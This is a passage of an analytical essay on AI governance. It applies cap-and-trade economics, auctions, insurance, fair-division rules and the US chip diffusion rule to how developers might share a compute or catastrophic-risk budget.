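|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | Job 1 waits | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | Job 2 runs, job 1 waits | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 and 1 | 2 and 2 | Job 1 runs, job 3 waits | 1.5 and 0.5 |

Luo and colleagues proved that a job among the first N runs immediately if it requests no more than its fair share of each block. The rule is also strategyproof, since a job that requests too much falls back in the queue and one that requests too little gets an amount it cannot use. No job would do better with the allocation of another job present at the same time, unless their largest requests are equal, and no waiting job could run on the remaining released budget. The proofs assume that a job has no use for part of its request, as would be true of a training run that needs 60 units and gains nothing from 50.

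Here too, fairness reduces the number of jobs completed. *DPack* (2022) presents a later scheduler that is less fair but completes 1.3 to 1.7 times as many jobs on a workload modelled on records from an Alibaba cluster.

Privacy loss is easier to count than catastrophic risk because a programmer can limit it in advance by choosing how much noise to add. That limit provably holds whatever an attacker tries, and the sum of the jobs' losses is a valid upper bound on their total loss even if the jobs are closely related. Luo and colleagues assume that programmers can be trusted to apply the noise correctly, and the system depends on their doing so. When a block of data uses up its budget, the scheduler retires it, and new data arrive with a new budget. An AI developer cannot set a training run's risk of catastrophe to exactly 0.1%, and new data would not replenish a budget for that risk.

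## Trading permits for compute and risk

Fixed quotas can leave part of a cap with developers that have little use for it. Trading permits can move that part to developers that value it more. Economists first developed the idea for pollution. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010) traces it to Ronald Coase. He argued in 1960 that a polluter and its victim would reach the same efficient outcome by bargaining, whichever of them held the legal right, as long as bargaining cost nothing and affected nobody else. Thomas Crocker and John Dales later proposed that a regulator fix total emissions, issue permits for that amount and let companies trade them.

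### Why the first owner may not matter

Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, turned the proposal into a theorem. The argument has four premises:

1. *A fixed cap.* The number of permits does not change, and each permit covers one unit of risk or compute.
2. *Accurate monitoring.* Nobody can use more units than they have permits for.
3. *Competitive trade.* Everyone can buy or sell at the same price without fees, and nobody is large enough to move that price.
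4. *Self-regarding parties.* Each party wants the most it can get from its own use and money, and does not mind who holds the other permits.

Using a permit costs a developer the market price, whether it buys the permit or already owns one it could sell. Each developer therefore uses a permit only if doing so is worth at least that price to it. When trading stops, one more permit is worth the same to every developer that uses any, so no further trade could raise the total benefit. This is true regardless of who first received the permits.

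Suppose developers A and B share a cap of 6 units of risk. When A uses a units and B uses b, the marginal value of risk is 12 − 2a per unit to A and 6 − b per unit to B. If each starts with 3 units, the marginal value is 6 to A and 3 to B. At a price of 4, A buys one unit from B. A then has 4 units and B has 2, and the marginal value is 4 to both. Averaged over the trade, the unit is worth 5 to A and 3.5 to B, so A gains 1 and B gains 0.5, for a joint gain of 1.5.

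In the table, a developer's payoff is the value of the risk it takes, plus what it earns from permits or minus what it spends on them:

| A and B start with | Final use in a competitive market | A's payoff | B's payoff | Final use if A controls the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 28 | 14 | 3.75 and 2.25 |
| 6 and 0 | 4 and 2 | 40 | 2 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| 0 and 6 | 4 and 2 | 16 | 26 | 3 and 3 |

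In a competitive market, the starting split of permits changes only who gets the money. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property, and they credit it with much of the political success of permit trading. In 1990, for example, the US Congress gave extra sulphur permits to power companies in Ohio, which won the support of one of the state's senators without weakening the cap. The starting split can still be unfair, and B has good reason to care whether it ends up with 2 or 26.

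The last column drops the third premise. If A has to buy permits and knows that its purchases raise the price, it buys fewer. If it starts with none, it stops at 3 units, and the developers miss out on the whole gain of 1.5. If A owns all the permits, it holds some back to keep the price high. Hahn and Stavins report that, in general, a market with a dominant company is efficient only if that company starts with exactly the number of permits it would want to end with. A market with five leading developers would probably have this problem, even if none bought permits just to keep them from rivals.

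### Allowances for inference

Two proposals from 2026 apply permit trading to AI. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and their scheme covers only the inference that serves customers. They think a limit on all AI computation would be too harsh on research. Company i receives free allowances of

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ,

where Oᵢ is the number of operations the company performs, B is a benchmark for the power each operation should need, and Cᵢ is an adjustment that is normally 1. A company whose operations each need Eᵢ of power can perform Aᵢ/Eᵢ of them with its allowances. It can buy more, sell what it doesn't need or save allowances for later years.

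To predict how companies would respond, Bornstein and Bedi assume that a model's errors fall as 1/xᵏ when the company uses x units of compute, and that each unit costs a. The company stops when the next unit would cost more than the improvement is worth, which gives

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If permits trade at price b, each unit costs a + b, and use falls to

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and a cost of 0.01, a company uses 10 units without permits. A permit price of 0.01 reduces that to 7.07. The formula does not include the company's own allowance, which is consistent with the independence property.

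Bornstein and Bedi conclude that their system always reduces computation, but they take the permit price as given. In a real market, the price depends on how many permits there are. Suppose all companies are identical. If each gets permits for 8 units, the price must be about 0.0056 for each to want exactly 8. If each gets permits for 10 units or more, the price is zero and no company reduces its computation.

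Such a surplus is quite possible because the allocation formula does not fix the total number of allowances. A company that doubles its operations also doubles its allowances. Bornstein and Bedi deliberately leave output uncapped because equal allowances would force OpenAI to turn away users, and companies might move abroad to escape a stricter scheme. They criticise pollution credit programmes for letting total emissions grow with the economy, but their own formula would let total computation grow in the same way.

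Basing permits on recent use also weakens the incentive to use less. If this year's use earns a company permits for 90% of that amount next year, then using a permit worth 0.01 earns back permits worth 0.009. The effective price is 0.001, and use falls from 10 to 9.5, instead of to 7.07 at the full price. More efficient chips don't tighten the limit. If power per operation halves and the benchmark halves too, each company can still perform as many operations as before.

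China's national carbon market has the same structure. *China's Nationwide CO2 Emissions Trading System*, by Goulder, Long and colleagues (2025), explains that a plant's allowances equal its output times a benchmark, which amounts to a subsidy for producing more. They expect the system's benefits to exceed its costs several times over. But they also predict that it will become more expensive than a true cap as targets tighten, and that auctioning some allowances would cut costs by 29–43%. Limiting power per operation may therefore be a reasonable way to save energy, but a safety cap has to fix the total first and use a benchmark only to divide it.

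### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes capping the total compute used for high-stakes training runs in each period. A regulator would set the cap and identify these runs using compute thresholds and signs of capability. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, and a run would need permits equal to its compute times the developer's multiplier.

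Suppose permits cost 4 each. A run of 10 units with a multiplier of 2 needs 20 permits, which cost 80. If better safeguards reduce the multiplier to 1, the run needs only 10 permits, which cost 40. The developer would spend up to 40 on those safeguards even if it cared only about its own profit.

With these multipliers, 100 permits let careless developers use 50 units of compute or careful ones use 100. If the multipliers are accurate, the scheme is effectively a risk budget. The evaluators' job is somewhat easier than under a full risk budget, because they need to judge only how dangerous developers are relative to one another. Still, developers would gain from low multipliers, just as they would from low risk estimates under a risk budget.

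The United States set a precedent for such weights when it limited ozone-depleting chemicals in 1988. Hahn and Stavins explain that it weighted each chemical by its potential to damage the ozone layer. That potential depends mostly on chemistry, whereas the danger of an AI model also depends on who uses it and what safeguards are in place.

Christoph would enforce the permits with random audits and escalating penalties. If a permit costs 4 and auditors check one run in ten, the fine for running without one has to exceed 40 to make cheating unprofitable. Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that developers might split their work into runs below the threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring for surveillance, but argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. This argument is persuasive for pollution, where regulators can correct a mistake in later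 years, but less persuasive when a single mispriced run could cause a catastrophe.

### Optimists at the auction

Christoph would auction permits and spend some of the revenue on audits and safety work in poorer countries. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar sale in the AI 2040 scenario, where permits for compute and robots go to the highest bidder. But an auction may give the permits to the developer that most underestimates the danger.

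Suppose a permit allows one training run. Success is worth 100 to whichever developer holds the permit, and a disaster would cost it 1,000. A developer that puts the risk of disaster at p expects to gain

100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p.

Developers who estimate the risk at 1%, 5% and 10% will therefore bid 89, 45 and nothing, respectively. If all three systems are equally dangerous and the true risk is 10%, nobody should start the run, yet the permit sells for at least 45. Trout (2024) similarly argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers across the industry are probably those that underestimate the risks most, a form of the winner's curse.

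Giving the permit to the most cautious developer wouldn't solve the problem if that developer could then sell it. The optimist would pay up to 89 for a permit the cautious developer doesn't want to use. A cautious developer that expected to suffer from the optimist's disaster might keep the permit to prevent the run. But if there were several cautious developers, each would want another to bear the expense.

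Bids alone can't distinguish a safe developer from an overconfident one. The optimist may have a safer system, in which case the permit has gone to the best holder. Bids also don't reflect the full harm if the developer can't pay for it. A company that would go bankrupt after losing 100 expects to gain 100 − 200p, so the three developers would bid 98, 90 and 80, and even the one that expects a disaster one time in ten would now want the permit.

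### Betting on the risk

Compulsory insurance would replace each developer's estimate of the risk with an insurer's. If full cover cost 50, the expected loss at a risk of 5%, the three developers would value the permit at 49, 45 and 40. Optimism would then give a bidder only a small advantage. However, each developer would look for the cheapest policy, so the most optimistic insurer would set the price.

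The forum writer Vaniver proposed a remedy in *Secondary Risk Markets*, while describing the idea as half-baked. Suppose Alice wants to borrow a camera worth $1,000. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice will break it, and Carol thinks the chance is 9%. Bob would insure the camera for $51. Carol thinks this is too cheap but has no way to profit from Bob's mistake. Vaniver's scheme would give Carol one:

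1. Bob puts up $2,000. Half of it is there to pay for the camera, and the other half backs bets that Alice will break it.
2. Bob has to offer those bets at every price from 0 to 100 cents per dollar of payout.
3. Bob buys back the $50 of bets priced at 5 cents or less. Carol buys the next $40, priced between 5 and 9 cents, for $2.80.
4. Anyone who disagrees with the resulting price can put up more money and offer more bets.

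Both expect to make 80 cents on Carol's purchase. As people trade, the price settles between their estimates, perhaps at 7%, and Alice pays $70 for insurance. She will then borrow the camera only if doing so is worth more than $70 to her. Money also moves from poor forecasters to good ones over time, whereas a permit auction just rewards whoever expects the most from success.

In the discussion that followed, a reader pointed out that a side bet between Bob and Carol does not change what Alice pays unless the insurance contract ties the premium to the market price. Bob could also buy back all of the bets and leave Carol with nothing to trade, so the rules would have to force him to sell to others. And Carol has a reason to hope that Alice breaks the camera, or even to help her break it. Sabotage would be a more serious worry if the bets were about AI systems.

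Such a market cannot price extinction. A bet that pays $1,000 if everyone dies is worthless to Carol whether the chance is 1% or 50%, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect. Its price would fall to zero even if the danger were high. Alternatively, an optimist could pay Carol $90 now, and Carol would repay $100 in a year if the world survives. But the optimist would need some assurance of repayment, and if Carol had to lock up $100 as a guarantee, the $90 would be no use to Carol before the disaster either. Vaniver concludes that people will have to bet on smaller questions that they can settle soon.

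Markets for smaller AI catastrophes have been slow to develop. Tan suggests catastrophe bonds as one way to make developers bear more of the cost of failure. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest they demand reflects how likely they think the disaster is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that investors know much less about frontier AI than developers do and would still need experts to assess the risk. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), these bonds do not yet exist for AI because nobody has agreed on which measurable event should trigger a payout.

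### Fees and compulsory indemnity

Charging developers a fee before each training run avoids having to collect from them after a disaster. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers of large models buy compulsory indemnity from the government, with the fee for each run based on its risk. For a 5% risk of a disaster costing 1,000, the fee would be 50. Trout concedes that a government could not compensate anyone for extinction. For that risk, the fee is in effect a tax, which can still discourage dangerous activity even though nobody will receive a payout.

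The government would estimate the harm from each type of disaster, and surveyed experts would estimate the probability. Each expert would give an estimate and predict the others' answers. Experts would earn more for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to be honest too.

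Developers would take part in the survey, and each would have a reason to understate its own risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. This would remove the incentive to understate, but a developer could raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating their risks. Including many independent experts would limit the effect of dishonest answers.

Pricing by risk matters because a cruder fee gives developers little reason to be careful. American nuclear plants used to pay an indemnity fee based on their maximum power output. As Trout points out, this encouraged operators to build smaller plants but not to run them more safely. A fee or quota based on compute alone would have the same flaw.

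For disasters that insurers can cover, Trout again draws on the nuclear industry. American nuclear insurers pool their funds, send engineers to inspect plants and share safety advice with all their customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) therefore recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, with one specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers it covers. A developer could not meet the mandate by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so has a commercial interest in the idea. But joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others, which neither a permit nor a tax does.

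The best point to impose a charge depends on the harm. To address lost jobs and shrinking tax revenue, harms that grow with use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing the text that AI models generate for customers. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that charges for irreversible harms should apply further upstream, close to the dangerous activity. They also warn that companies may simply pay a tax and carry on as before.

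### Fixing the price or the total

That warning describes the main difference between a fee and a cap. A fee fixes the price of risk and lets the total vary, while a cap fixes the total and lets the price vary. With full information, the two are equivalent. In the example with A and B, a fee of 4 per unit leads them to use 6 units in total, and a cap of 6 units leads to a price of 4.

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when the regulator is unsure what the regulated activity is worth. Suppose each unit of risk turns out to be worth 2 more to both developers than the regulator expected. Under the fee, their total rises to 9. Under the cap, the total stays at 6 and the price rises to 6. The better result depends on how the harm grows:

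| Harm from one more unit | Best total | Loss under the fee | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at any total | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 at a total of 6, rising by 2 with each further unit | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.75 |

Let c be the rate at which the value of another unit to the developers falls as the total grows, and h the rate at which the harm from another unit rises. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about that value, the expected advantage of a fee over a cap is

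σ²(c − h) / (2c²).

In the example, c is 2/3 and σ² is 4, so the formula gives 3 for the first row and −6 for the second, matching the table. A fee is better when c is larger than h, and a cap is better when h is larger.

For AI, the formula may favour a fee for risk and a cap for compute. If each permit covers a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the hundredth permit adds about as much expected harm as the first, so h is close to zero, which favours a fee. With compute, the danger may rise steeply past a level that nobody can identify in advance, which favours a cap. A value of c close to zero also favours a cap. If developers in a race value the next unit almost as much as the last, a fee set slightly too low could lead to a huge increase in the total. Weitzman observes that planners will often prefer fixed quantities because they are better at preventing very bad mistakes. Since developers can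 count compute far more reliably than risk, a cap on compute looks like the safer choice for now.

Trade within the cap can increase danger if units are not interchangeable. Suppose the danger from each developer grows with the square of its own use. If developers A and B have 3 units each and B sells one to A, the sum of the squares rises from 18 to 20, although the total is still 6. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to permits and finds that trade is never the best option when harms are independent in this way, and that either fixed quotas or fees do better.

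Saving permits for later can have a similar effect. In an earlier example, each year's risk was the square of total compute divided by 100,000. If developers use 100 units in each of two years, the chance of catastrophe over both years is 19%. If they save half of the first year's permits and use 150 units in the second year, the chance rises to 24%. Letting companies bank permits makes sense for pollutants that build up over decades, but a compute cap should probably restrict banking.

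### The record of emissions markets

Studies of emissions markets have tested the independence property fairly directly. Hahn and Stavins describe a study of a market for air pollution permits in Los Angeles, where regulators randomly assigned companies to one of two permit schedules. The study found no significant link between the permits companies started with and those they ended up with. Another study found no sign that free carbon permits affected companies' production decisions in Spain.

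Trading in the American market for sulphur dioxide permits also cut the cost of reducing emissions by $250 million to $1.6 billion a year, from about $3 billion under conventional rules. Companies missed some savings, particularly at first. By one estimate, they spent $280 million more than necessary in 1995, partly because few of them were trading yet. In an earlier market for permits to put lead in petrol, refineries sometimes sold permits that later proved invalid, so buyers had to investigate the sellers.

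Setting the total has been harder. In the example with A and B, the developers would use 12 units in total if permits were free, so a cap of 12 or more has no effect and permits become worthless. Christoph recounts that after the European Union launched its carbon market in 2005, regulators issued too many permits and prices crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%, although other changes, such as cheaper renewable energy, also contributed. In the north-eastern United States, a recession left a new carbon cap with almost no effect.

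Caps can also prove too tight for regulators to maintain. When California's electricity crisis pushed up permit prices in Los Angeles in 2000, officials removed power stations from the market. AI developers would try to loosen a cap by overstating their needs before it began and by asking for exemptions once permits became expensive. Europe had years to correct its surplus of permits, but correcting a surplus of AI permits would not undo a catastrophe that had happened in the meantime.

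The successful markets also had many more participants than an AI market would. Europe's market covered about 11,500 sites, and no company received as much as 6% of the permits. The American market for ozone-depleting chemicals is a closer match, because DuPont had 49% of production and the top two companies together had 75%. The United States met its limits, but Hahn and Stavins found no research on whether trading saved money or whether the two companies manipulated prices. The sulphur market is somewhat reassuring because its four largest companies received 43% of the permits and researchers found no evidence that they abused their position.

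A market that included both American and Chinese developers would also depend on their governments. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, countries could trade parts of their emissions targets. Hahn and Stavins doubted that this market would be efficient, because governments pursue goals other than low costs and the largest can influence prices. More importantly, no court or regulator could compel a sovereign state to comply. Trade can move permits to whoever values them most, but it gives nobody a reason to stay within the cap if they can exceed it without penalty.

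## Who is entitled to what at the start

In a competitive permit market, developer B can end up with a payoff of 2 or 26 depending only on who receives the permits first. Rivals would therefore argue about the first allocation even if it had no effect on who finally used the compute. Six principles cover most of what they could say:

| Basis for shares | Argument | Hidden premise | Behaviour it rewards |
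|---|---|---|---|
| Equality per developer | Nobody has a better claim than anyone else | Everyone agrees on what counts as one developer | Splitting into several companies |
| Population of the home country | Each person has an equal claim to a global limit | Governments pass the benefit on to their people | Moving to a populous country |
| Past use | Companies invested in good faith under the old rules | The old distribution was legitimate | Building before the baseline year |
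| Output against an efficiency standard | Those who do more with each unit should get more | Outputs are comparable and worth having | Padding output |
| Safety record | Careful developers endanger others less | Past incidents predict future risk | Taking care, but also hiding incidents |
| Auction with shared proceeds | Nobody owns the cap, so users should pay everyone else | High bids reflect good uses, not just wealth | Raising capital |

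The choice of allocation rule can reverse which country gets the larger share. If the United States and China divided 100 units in proportion to population, the United States would get roughly 20 and China 80. If they divided them in proportion to the compute that has reached each country since 2022, the United States would get 88 and China 12.

Past use is the basis that leading companies will accept most readily, but announcing it in advance encourages developers to build up before the baseline is set. Suppose two developers have 100 chips each and will divide a cap of 100 units in proportion to the chips they hold in December. If one buys 50 more, its quota rises from 50 to 60. If both do, each still gets 50, and together they have spent money on 100 chips that the cap leaves idle. Using a baseline year that has already passed removes this incentive but leaves newer companies with nothing.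 The argument that companies invested in good faith is also much weaker for a risk budget than for compute, because a company may have a fair claim to keep chips it paid for, but having endangered people in the past gives it no right to continue.

An efficiency standard works best when output is easy to count. Suppose the standard is one unit of compute per million answers, and two developers each supply 50 million, so each gets 50 units. If one needs only 40, it has 10 to spare. If the other needs 60, it has to become more efficient or buy permits. Research has no comparable unit of output, and even a count of answers can include trivial ones. Under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, padding output would also raise the total.

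Safety records are an appealing basis for allocation, but they contain little information when serious incidents are rare. A developer with a 1% chance of a serious incident in each training run has a 90% chance of completing ten runs without one. A developer with a 5% chance per run still has a 60% chance. A quota based on clean records would therefore often reward luck and penalize companies that report their incidents honestly.

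If permits are auctioned, the parties still have to decide who is entitled to the money. In the permit example with a cap of 6 units and a price of 4, the auction raises 24. If A and B share the proceeds equally, their payoffs are 28 and 14, the same as if each had received 3 free permits. If the public gets the proceeds, their payoffs are 16 and 2.

### When claims exceed the cap

Whatever the principle, the developers' claims may add up to more than the cap. Bankruptcy courts face the same problem when a company owes more than it has. The political scientist Barry O'Neill formulated the problem mathematically in 1982, and the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler used his formulation in 1985 to explain some puzzling divisions of an estate in the Talmud.

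Suppose A, B and C have claims of 100, 200 and 300 on 200 units. Proportional division gives each the same fraction of its claim. Equal awards gives each the same amount, but never more than its claim. Equal losses takes the same amount from each claim, but never more than the whole claim. The last column shows what C would get by posing as three firms with claims of 100 each:

| Rule | A | B | C | C posing as three firms |
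|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 120 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 | 60 |
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 | 120 |

The Talmud rule starts from a dispute over a garment. One person claims all of it and another claims half. The second concedes half to the first, and they split the contested half equally, so the first gets three-quarters. Aumann and Maschler proved that, for any number of claimants, exactly one division treats every pair this way. Here, A and B have 125 units between them. A claims 100, so it concedes 25 to B, and they split the other 100 equally. That gives A 50 and B 75, as in the table.

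The Talmud rule divides the resource by equal awards until everyone has half their claim, and then by equal losses. With 400 units, the three claimants would get 50, 125 and 225. This is a sensible compromise between small and large claimants, but it does not remove the incentive to split. If there are 200 units and C poses as three firms, each of the five claimants gets 40 under both the Talmud rule and equal awards.

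The equal-losses rule has the opposite weakness, because it rewards merging. C would lose by splitting, but A and B could merge, claim 300 units together and get 100 instead of 50.

Among rules that treat equal claims equally and give nobody less than zero, proportional division is the only one under which claimants cannot gain by splitting or merging their claims. If the three claims are split into six claims of 100, equal treatment gives each 33.3 units. Merging these back into the original claims cannot change any group's total, because a higher total would reward merging and a lower one would reward splitting. A, B and C must therefore get 33.3, 66.7 and 100 units.

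Proportional division is vulnerable to exaggeration instead. If C doubled its claim to 600, it would get 133.3 units. Under equal awards, C would gain nothing by doing this, because every developer already gets less than it claimed. Proportional division is therefore better when auditors can verify claims, for example by counting chips, but can't verify who controls each company. Equal awards is safer when they can trace ownership but can't check how much compute a developer needs.

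### Unequal claims and unequal starts

For unequal claims, weighted envy-freeness requires

v(i, i)/wᵢ ≥ v(i, j)/wⱼ

for every pair, where wᵢ is party i's weight and v(i, j) is the value i puts on j's share. When all units are alike, only proportional division passes. With several kinds of compute, many divisions may pass, including that of a market with budgets equal to the weights.

For whole clusters, Chakraborty, Igarashi and co-authors showed in 2021 that a picking order can satisfy a weighted one-item test. The next pick always goes to the developer with the fewest picks relative to its weight. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 1, 2 and 3 and divide the six clusters from the section on envy. All three start with no picks, so they need a tie-break, and with so few clusters it can matter more than the weights. If it favours C, C gets clusters it values at 54 out of 100, B gets 34 and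 A gets 16, which is close to their shares of the total weight. If it favours A, A gets cluster 1, worth 40, while C gets only 36 despite having half the total weight. Both results pass, because the test permits C's envy over a single cluster.

Weights give more to developers with stronger claims, but an allocator could instead give more to those that start with less. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, add each party's starting position to the value of what it receives and compare the totals to test for envy. Their motivating case is an Indian charity that can make a limited number of calls to new mothers in a health programme and wants to bring the least engaged up to the level of the others.

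Adding starting positions can make even the one-item test impossible to meet. In one example, two parties divide four identical items. One starts at 1 and gains 3 from each item, while the other starts at 10 and gains 10 from each. If the richer party gets anything, the poorer one needs at least three items to meet the test. But then the richer party has one item and a total of 20, and it values the poorer one's position at 21 even with one item removed. If the richer party gets nothing, it envies the poorer one even more.

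Boehmer and Kreisel therefore weaken the test. When a richer party looks at a poorer party's share, it first sets aside items that the poorer one needed to catch up. A modified round-robin always passes:

1. Only the parties with the lowest starting position pick at first.
2. When everyone picking has reached the starting position of the next group, that group joins and picks immediately.
3. This continues until nothing is left.

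If three developers start with 50, 20 and 10 units of compute, they could divide six clusters of 10 units each by letting whoever has the least pick next. The smallest developer picks once and ties the second at 20. Those two then alternate until the clusters run out, and the three finish with 50, 50 and 40. Nash's bargaining solution, with the starting amounts as fallbacks, would instead give each developer 20 more units, leaving them with 70, 40 and 30.

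The leader gains nothing from the first division, so it has good reason to refuse it. Boehmer and Kreisel acknowledge that their test also requires someone to know all the starting positions and compare utilities between parties. They defend this requirement for cases where a central decision-maker has an objective measure. Rival developers could count one another's chips, but they have no central decision-maker. The guarantee also fails for some preferences with diminishing returns.

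### A quota scheme for countries

The United States came close to imposing compute quotas on most of the world in January 2025. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, would have sorted countries into three tiers:

- *Close allies.* The first tier consisted of 18 countries, according to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), and they could import advanced chips almost without restriction.
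- *Most other countries.* Each could import chips with a combined performance equal to about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that this tier stretched from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. A country could double its quota through an agreement with the United States, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained.
- *Countries under an American arms embargo, including China.* Officials would normally refuse any export licence.

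ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that every country in the middle tier had the same allocation, whatever its size. That meant about one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 180 in Switzerland.

Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reports that a company from the middle tier could buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years if it met strict security standards. That is more than six times a country's basic quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips for an unapproved company would count against its host country's quota. Once the company was approved, its new chips would not count, so the quota did not cap the total compute in a country.

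American and allied companies could qualify for a different limit, based on how many advanced chips they had. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) says they had to keep at least 75% of these chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with a million chips could therefore have put 70,000 in a country whose own quota was 50,000. Small orders did not count against any country's quota.

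The rule combined several of the principles in the first table, but the parties it limited had not agreed to it. One government chose the tiers and the numbers and set no cap for itself. Egan (2025) describes the reaction in *Global Compute and National Security*. The European Commission argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's deputy prime minister called the country's exclusion from the top tier "incomprehensible", Israel convened an emergency panel, and India signalled that it would object. Egan thinks the perceived loss of sovereignty may have done as much damage as any practical effect, even in countries with no plans to use as much compute as the rule allowed. Adjusting the numbers would not have resolved the concern about sovereignty.

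Other critics thought the rule would backfire. Oracle, an American cloud company, warned that it would benefit Chinese suppliers, and Brookings published *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. Anthropic, however, asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule, which its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called essential to competing with China and stopping chip smuggling. Anthropic is based in the United States, which faced no quota, so the company's support is not evidence that the parties under the quotas could have accepted them.

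The quotas never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for burdening companies and downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and promised a replacement.

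Individual deals came first. Egan reports that an agreement with the United Arab Emirates that month included plans for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times the number of H100s in a basic three-year quota. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) adds that the Emirates accepted American security conditions and committed to investing about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade. In early 2026, BIS drafted a rule with tiers based on purchase size. Buyers of more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed security assurances from their government and matching investment in American AI. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March.

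In November 2026, a new rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule from the regulations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded qualifying American-owned buyers. It also requires a licence for chips in any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. That threshold equals about 760 H100s on the diffusion rule's scale.

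Countries in the former middle tier no longer have numerical quotas. Some countries can now get far more chips than the diffusion rule allowed, but their access depends on what they can offer the US government. The rule's quotas were crude, but each country at least knew in advance what it could expect.

### People who hold no quota

Governments could protest about their chip quotas, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no part in negotiations among developers. If five developers each get a fifth of a risk budget, none envies another, whether the budget is 1% a year or 10%. Yet the larger budget allows ten times as much risk to everyone else.

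The earlier example with a public good shows how leaving people out can distort the total. A counted a catastrophe as a loss of 375 and B as a loss of 250, and their best joint total was 80 units of compute. If people outside the negotiation count it as a loss of 625, as much as A and B combined, the best total for everyone is 40 units. That figure excludes what outsiders gain from AI, which would raise it. Even a perfectly fair bargain between A and B has no mechanism for finding the best total for everyone.

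One response is that nobody may expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent. Drivers and airlines do so every day, but most people who face the risks of traffic also benefit from roads, and many of them drive, so they impose similar risks on one another. Someone in a country with no AI industry bears part of the risk of an AI catastrophe but cannot impose a comparable risk on others. The demand for consent is therefore stronger for AI than for traffic, although requiring it from each of eight billion people would let any one of them stop AI development.

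Compensating people for a risk does not require their unanimous consent, but the payment has to come in advance if the catastrophe might leave nobody to pay. Suppose each person would accept $100 a year for a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. At the same rate, a 1% risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion a year worldwide, which is about seven times the world's annual output. Even a tenth of that would be most of the world's output. Developers could reasonably reply that cheaper medicine and faster growth are compensation in kind, if those benefits reach the people who bear the risk. But judging by these figures, the benefits would probably have to be extraordinary to justify a budget of 1% a year.

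The risk contracts discussed earlier are meant to combine consent with payment by letting people sell their allowances. But a catastrophe would also affect people who refused to sell. If half the world sold its allowances and half kept them, the total risk would be half what it would be if everyone sold, but everyone would face it. The scheme gives each person a small influence over the total risk, which is valuable but falls well short of consent.

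A collective veto deals with this more directly. It would give people outside the industry the kind of power B had in the section on bargaining, and their fallback would be a world without the risky activity. If each of nearly 200 governments had a veto, any of them could hold out for a larger payment, so a qualified majority would be more workable. This assumes that governments represent their people's interest in safety, and some would surely trade that interest for chips or investment. They would be less tempted to do so if they could veto only the size of the cap, leaving the developers to divide it among themselves.

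## Agreements that hold without an enforcer

A veto over the cap would give outsiders some control over the total, but it would not make developers keep to their quotas. If no court or government can compel them, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach.

### When keeping a quota pays

Suppose developers A and B each get a payoff of 10 a year while both keep to their quotas. If A exceeds its quota and B does not, A gets 14 that year and B gets 2. B then abandons its quota for good, and each gets 6 a year in the race that follows. B's threat to do this is credible because, once A is racing, B does better by racing too.

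The discount factor, δ, is what a unit of utility next year is worth today. Keeping the quota for ever is worth 10/(1 − δ) to A, and cheating is worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping is at least as good when

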